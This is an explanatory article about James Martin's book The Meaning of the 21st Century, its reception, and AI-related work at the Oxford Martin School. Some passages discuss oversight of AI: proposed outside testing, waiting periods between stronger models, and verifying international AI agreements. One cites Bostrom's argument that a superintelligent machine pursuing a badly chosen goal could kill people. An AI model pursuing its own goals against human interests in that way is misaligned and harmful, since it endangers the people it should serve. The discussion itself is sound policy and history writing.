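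Martin's claim that several small risks can add up to a large one is stronger. A risk of 0.7% a year, for example, compounds to about a 50% chance over a century. He also argues that if technology keeps accelerating for a thousand years, it must at some point become too dangerous to live with unless people act to make themselves safe. That is plausible, but Martin then says that the point will "probably" come in the 21st century, and his thought experiment gives no reason to favor that century over the other nine.

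None of this is much evidence about machine intelligence in particular. Rees's number covers disasters of every kind, and the worries Martin attributes to him are big-budget experiments and a lone maverick who sets off something uncontrollable.

By 2012, Martin seems to have been more confident of humanity's survival than the figure he had been quoting implied. Danaylov (2012), in *Voices from Oxford*, summarizes an interview in which Martin stressed that humanity will survive the century. He saw a choice between a new era of civilization and a century of disasters and near extinction.

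### Rules, restraint and rivals

Martin wanted a Highway Code for powerful technology, and wanted society to speed up the best technologies and suppress the worst. In the extracts from the 2006 text in *21st Century Thinking*, he says that technologies that help spread weapons of mass destruction "should be stopped if possible". He kept the sentence, including "if possible", in the revision.

According to the 2008 blog review *The Meaning of the 21st Century by James Martin*, the book also recommends a form of the precautionary principle, under which researchers choose to stop work they fear will lead to an immensely dangerous weapon. The reviewer's example is a smallpox virus modified to resist vaccines. These proposals concern weapons and germs. For computers, the 2007 article offers only "technical controls", and a bookseller's summary of Martin's book includes "Manage computer intelligence"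 among ten challenges. Martin doesn't describe the controls in the article, or say who would design them or how anyone would check that they still worked on a machine that had rewritten itself several times. Checking them would be especially hard if, as Martin believed, people cannot follow what such a machine is doing.

The 2008 reviewer saw a problem with restraint. If one group of researchers stops, others may carry on for their own advantage, probably in secret, and the responsible scientists will lack the knowledge to counter what the others produce. Good had come to a similar conclusion about AI. According to a passage from James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, quoted on a Roanoke College page, he thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

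Martin himself gives the best example of the problem. In the revised chapter, he describes how health workers eradicated smallpox and how the Soviet Union treated this as a military opportunity, because smallpox became an attractive weapon once the rest of the world had given it up. In total secrecy, the Soviet Union built a facility that could make up to 100 tons of weapons-grade smallpox a year and modified missiles to deliver it.

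Martin's closest thing to a reply was political. He writes that no country can solve any of the mega-problems alone, and in 2010 he told Santamaria that the world would probably need another layer of government on top of national ones, but one that did not interfere with sovereignty. Such a body could not inspect a secret laboratory, so it would have done nothing about the Soviet smallpox. His other answer was more technology. Robohub's *Paradigm shift* (2013) quotes him telling a New York conference, days before his death, that advanced technology "causes us to need even more advanced technology in order to survive". This may well be true, but it also gives every country a reason not to fall behind.

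*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows what the missing detail might look like. It proposes legislation that would require the leading laboratories to carry out risk assessments and undergo outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. The legislation would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

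The waiting period limits how much each improvement can speed up the next. A compulsory wait of 90 days allows only about four improvements a year, or six if the wait is 60 days, however clever the machines become. The endless series of improvements therefore no longer fits into four years. Growth could still be very fast, but people would have some weeks to examine each model before it was used to develop its successor.

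Such a law would bind only the laboratories in its jurisdiction, so the objection about rivals applies to Amodei as well as to Martin. The objection may be weaker for AI than for germs. Martin notes that the entire smallpox collection at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta would have fit in a handbag. Training a leading AI model takes a data center that uses as much electricity as a town, which would be much harder for a rival to hide.

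## Reception and influence

An amateur raised the objection about rivals in a 2008 blog review of the book. Professional reviewers were more interested in what Martin wrote about water, climate and terrorism, and several wrote at most one sentence about machine intelligence.

### What reviewers made of the machines

The science writer John Gribbin was skeptical of the AI forecast in his November 2006 review for the Independent. He wrote that Martin expected growing computer power to lead to a "singularity" by the middle of the 21st century, and recalled reading something similar in the mid-1950s, when paradise was promised for 2000.

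The mid-century date is puzzling because Martin's revised first chapter puts the Singularity after the canyon. Gribbin was reviewing the whole first edition, so Martin may have given a date in its AI chapters and later dropped it. Gribbin may also have made a vaguer forecast sound more precise. If he reported the date correctly, the first edition put the Singularity within the canyon, and Martin only later adopted the comforting order in which scarcity comes first and the Singularity follows.

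Gribbin's memory of the 1950s is a fair reason to distrust any predicted date, but it doesn't refute Martin's argument. Gribbin took the word to mean a computer much more intelligent than people, which leaves out the chain reaction. Whether programs can learn to improve programs doesn't depend on what magazines promised in 1955. METR's recent measurements suggest that mid-century is, if anything, a late estimate.

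Publishers Weekly's review quotes a sentence from the book that conveys Martin's view of non-human-like (NHL) intelligence better than most of his longer explanations do. Martin wrote that human intelligence is broad and fairly shallow, while machine intelligence is "very narrow but can be miles deep". The reviewer joked that the description of human intelligence also fit the book, but did not comment on the description of machine intelligence.

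Of the book's forecasts about AI, Kirkus Reviews mentioned only "electronic brain appendages" that might help people think their way out of global warming, which it listed among the book's "weird-science possibilities". A reviewer for bioethics.ac.uk named nanotechnology and genetic modification as future dangers but didn't mention AI. Nature published a two-page review, *Future perfect?*, in its issue of 3 August 2006. The Guardian focused instead on the Transition Generation, under the headline "Only teenagers can save the planet!" In 2008, a blogger explained what NHL intelligence was and how it differed from the usual idea of AI.

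Reviewers could have looked into I. J. Good's argument, which was forty years old by then. But Martin's book has 24 chapters, and readers who had just read that the oceans were dying may have paid less attention to what it said about computers.

### Breadth, optimism and vague plans

The commonest complaint was that the book covers too much. Publishers Weekly called it "sometimes scatterbrained" and thought it should have been two or three books. The bioethics.ac.uk reviewer found some subjects treated simplistically, which would annoy readers who knew them well, and the blogger compared the book to a series of slide presentations cobbled together. (Martin had, after all, made his fortune from seminars.)

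Martin had good reason to cover so many subjects, since his thesis is that many problems reach a crisis in the same decades and make one another worse. A book about a single problem, such as water, couldn't show that. But the American edition has 431 pages, or about 18 per chapter, which leaves little room for subjects like climate change or nanotechnology.

Gribbin found mistakes in the parts of the book whose subjects he knew. He called the explanation of hurricanes "woefully misleading" and objected to the statement that the Sun is slightly hotter than usual, because Martin doesn't say what "usual" means. The statement appears among the extracts from the 2006 text in *21st Century Thinking*. Martin makes the error worse by using the statement to argue that the planet is in a period of natural warming, on top of the warming that people cause. Gribbin was right, and the error concerns a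 main subject of the book. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2007 that changes in the Sun since 1750 had added about 0.12 watts per square meter to the planet's heating, against about 1.6 from human activity. Satellite measurements show no upward trend in the Sun's output since the late 1970s.

Martin was optimistic that solutions exist but much less so that anyone would use them, so the charge of careless optimism is only half right. Kirkus thought his outlook sometimes verged on "Pollyanna territory", a fair description of the example it gave, his prediction that by 2050 people would know one another's cultures so well that they would stop shooting at each other. But in the 2006 extracts Martin also writes that the most powerful people have little understanding of the solutions and little incentive to apply them. He separates the right thing to do from what is most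 likely to happen, and he thinks the poorest countries will most likely spiral into worse conditions. In a later interview, for The Independent's *The $100 man* (2011), he predicted that business as usual would bring a "giga-famine" by mid-century, killing more than a billion people.

Martin was more careless about the side effects of his own proposals. The bioethics.ac.uk reviewer quotes him on dividing the public into security categories, which he admits is contentious today but "may not be in the future". This doesn't answer the objections, since people might drop them because they had got used to being watched.

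The same reviewer asked how Martin expected anyone to carry out his recommendations. Martin criticized large bureaucratic governments, but he also wanted governments to collect a great deal of data and impose environmental restrictions. The criticism is weaker for proposals that need no government plan. For example, a farmer might buy one of the intelligent water pumps Martin recommends because it pays for itself through the water it saves. Most of his leverage factors are similarly cheap and practical. The criticism is much stronger where somebody gains by refusing to cooperate, as with carbon emissions or weapons research, and strongest for AI, where he offered only unspecified "technical controls".

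Gribbin's conclusion was gloomier than any of these criticisms. He doubted that the necessary political, social and religious reforms would happen, and expected any civilization beyond the canyon to have at most a quarter of the present population. He ended with "Unless? Forget it." Penguin's *Praise for The Meaning Of The 21st Century* nevertheless opens by quoting him as calling the book definitely a "must read". The quotation comes from the first half of a sentence whose second half explains why the reforms are unlikely.

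Much of the other praise came from people with ties to Martin:

- Martin Rees, who called it "a wonderful book" in a bookseller's list of endorsements, was the source of its fifty-fifty odds, and Martin interviewed him for the film.
- Susan Greenfield, on the same list, directed an institute within the school that Martin had funded.
- Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat whom Penguin quotes from the Times Literary Supplement, was another of Martin's interviewees. His byline in *The long look backwards to find a story of ourselves* gives him as director of the Policy Foresight Programme at Oxford's James Martin Institute, a post he still held when the programme published *Can Britain Feed Itself?* (2008).

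They may all have been sincere, but their comments are publicity. The claim in the Oxford Martin School's lecture notice that the book was "declared the most borrowed non-fiction book in libraries in 2007" is also publicity. The notice doesn't include the country or who declared it.

### The film and the Turing Lecture

Martin planned a film from the start. In 2004 Publishers Weekly expected a four-part documentary for American public television, with Martin as narrator. He instead produced a single film himself. Michael Douglas, a neighbor in Bermuda, narrated it after seeing an early version. Martin had talked at length to 70 or 80 scientists and public figures and filmed many of the conversations. Bermuda's Royal Gazette lists John McCain, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Gordon Moore, of Moore's Law, among those who appear.

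The best-supported date for the film is 2007. The Oxford Martin School's *Special Film Preview* (2008) gives that year, a length of 100 minutes and Sean O'Sullivan as director. Microsoft's notice for a talk by Martin announces the American premiere at the Seattle Art Museum on Tuesday, June 26, which matches the 2007 calendar. Williamson's obituary says the film came out at the same time as the book, which is too early. The Real Time Club's *RTC Dinner on Charting Extraordinary Futures* (2014) gives the year 2009 with words from the film's synopsis, perhaps because so few people had seen the film before then.

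Before the Seattle event, or soon after, Martin went to an ocean research institute in Bermuda and showed a version that still needed a final edit. He brought the film to an Oxford cinema in March 2008. A one-hour version was free online by October 2010, according to *Michael Douglas Narrates Martin Documentary* (2010), an article on the school's website.

Danaylov (2010), in *James Martin's The Meaning Of The 21st Century*, noted that the film included interviews with Ray Kurzweil, Hugo de Garis and Nick Bostrom, all prominent speakers on AI. De Garis, an AI researcher, had argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines would end in a war that killed billions. Viewers of all three interviews would have heard a wider range of views on AI than most reviewers of the book had reported.

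On 19 February 2008 Martin gave the Turing Lecture, an annual event of Britain's engineering and computing societies, at Savoy Place in London. It was titled "Target Earth", and he gave a talk of the same title in Oxford three weeks later. The blog post *Dr. James Martin's 'Target Earth', the 2008 Turing Lecture* lists the twelve mega-problems he presented. Runaway computer intelligence isn't on the list, but "Failed Nations" appears twice, so it could be the problem the blogger missed. The blogger also recorded that Martin discussed Kurzweil's predictions and how accelerating technology would affect humanity's ability to respond to the mega-problems. Martin seems to have presented computers mainly as a help.

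### Who took up the book

Later researchers on AI and existential risk rarely cite *The Meaning of the 21st Century*. Its AI forecasts mostly reached people already interested in the Singularity. Danaylov recommended the film on his Singularity Weblog and interviewed Martin in 2011. Andrew Crofts, a well-known ghostwriter, wrote *The Change Agent* about Martin's life and ideas, and told Danaylov's readers that the Singularity was "now upon us". Martin had invited Crofts to his island hoping he would write about these ideas, so the book is little evidence of independent influence.

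Researchers understandably passed over *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, since Good and Vernor Vinge had already made its central argument and Kurzweil had published a longer version with numbers the year before. Martin's distinctive contribution was NHL intelligence, but the term never caught on. His environmental vocabulary didn't catch on either. Politicians did not adopt "eco-affluence", his word for living well without damaging the planet, although the blogger had predicted in 2008 that they soon would.

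### How much Martin gave

Martin's funding of the James Martin 21st Century School at Oxford had far more effect than his book, and did not result from it. Oxford founded the school in June 2005, more than a year before the book was published. Both grew out of the same worry, and Martin was already under contract for the book in 2004. If anything, the school helped the book by giving Martin a platform and an Oxford title. Publishers Weekly thought the text often read like a course catalogue for his new institute.

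Martin gave $150 million in all to what has been called the Oxford Martin School since 2010. He gave the first $100 million in 2005. In 2009 he offered up to $50 million more if other donors would match it, and within about a year they had, which brought the appeal's total to $100 million including his share. Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* lists George Soros among the matching donors. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* reports 30 matching donors and 19 new research programs.

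The figures in pounds differ largely because of exchange rates. The first $100 million was worth about £55 million in 2005, when a pound bought $1.82. The Guardian valued it at £72.5 million in March 2009, after the pound had fallen to about $1.38, and Philanthropy Impact valued it at £66 million a year later. Williamson gives £60 million and dates the gift to 2004. Oxford's student newspapers reported £100 million, presumably mistaking dollars for pounds. Crofts's "well in excess of £100-million" is too high even for both gifts together, which came to about £99 million at Philanthropy Impact's rate.

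For some years this made Martin the largest donor in Oxford's history. Stephen Schwarzman, an American financier, overtook him in 2019 with £150 million.

### AI research at the school

The school's most important connection with AI was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed from its founding in 2005. The institute belonged to both Martin's school and Oxford's philosophy faculty. The James Martin 21st Century School's *2009H Newsletter* (2009) lists "Future of Humanity" as one of 15 programs, alongside stem cells, migration and the oceans, so AI was a small part of what Martin funded.

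Some of the institute's work departed from its benefactor's ideas. In 2008 Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for copying a human brain into a computer, which Martin considered nonsense. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal in ways that killed them all, a danger Martin had left out of his account of existential risk. The book did much to make AI risk a respectable subject.

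Martin deserves some credit for this, because he backed the institute when very few funders would have. But Bostrom had published his first major paper on existential risk in 2002, before the school existed, and the institute later grew mainly on other donors' money. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

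The school's best-known work on AI is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. With a group of AI researchers, they judged whether a computer could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a program on those judgments, using nine measured features of each job, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity it needs. The program estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment.

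Newspapers often reported Frey and Osborne's estimate as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs computers could technically do, "perhaps over the next decade or two", not how many employers would replace. Martin's 2010 figure of 80% was bolder, and he gave no method for it.

Later work produced a much lower estimate. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, many of them hard to automate. Using workers' own descriptions of their tasks, they put the share of American jobs at high risk of automation at 9%. American payrolls, meanwhile, grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 158 million in 2024.

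Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has proved less accurate than the total. They gave truck drivers a 79% chance of being automatable, graphic designers 8% and writers 4%, because they thought creative work would be hard for computers. Language and image models then learned to write and draw while nearly all trucks still had drivers. Martin had made the same mistake when he expected creative work to remain with people. Frey and Osborne revisited their assumptions in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023).

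By 2025 the school also had an AI Governance Initiative, directed by the political scientist Robert Trager, which works on the question Martin left open. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how countries could check that their rivals were keeping an agreement on AI, assuming that some would try to cheat. They concluded that governments could verify many such agreements, though verifying some would first require years of work on the technology. Having inspectors count chips and check what a data center is running is a more modest idea than Martin's extra layer of world government, and countries might conceivably agree to it.
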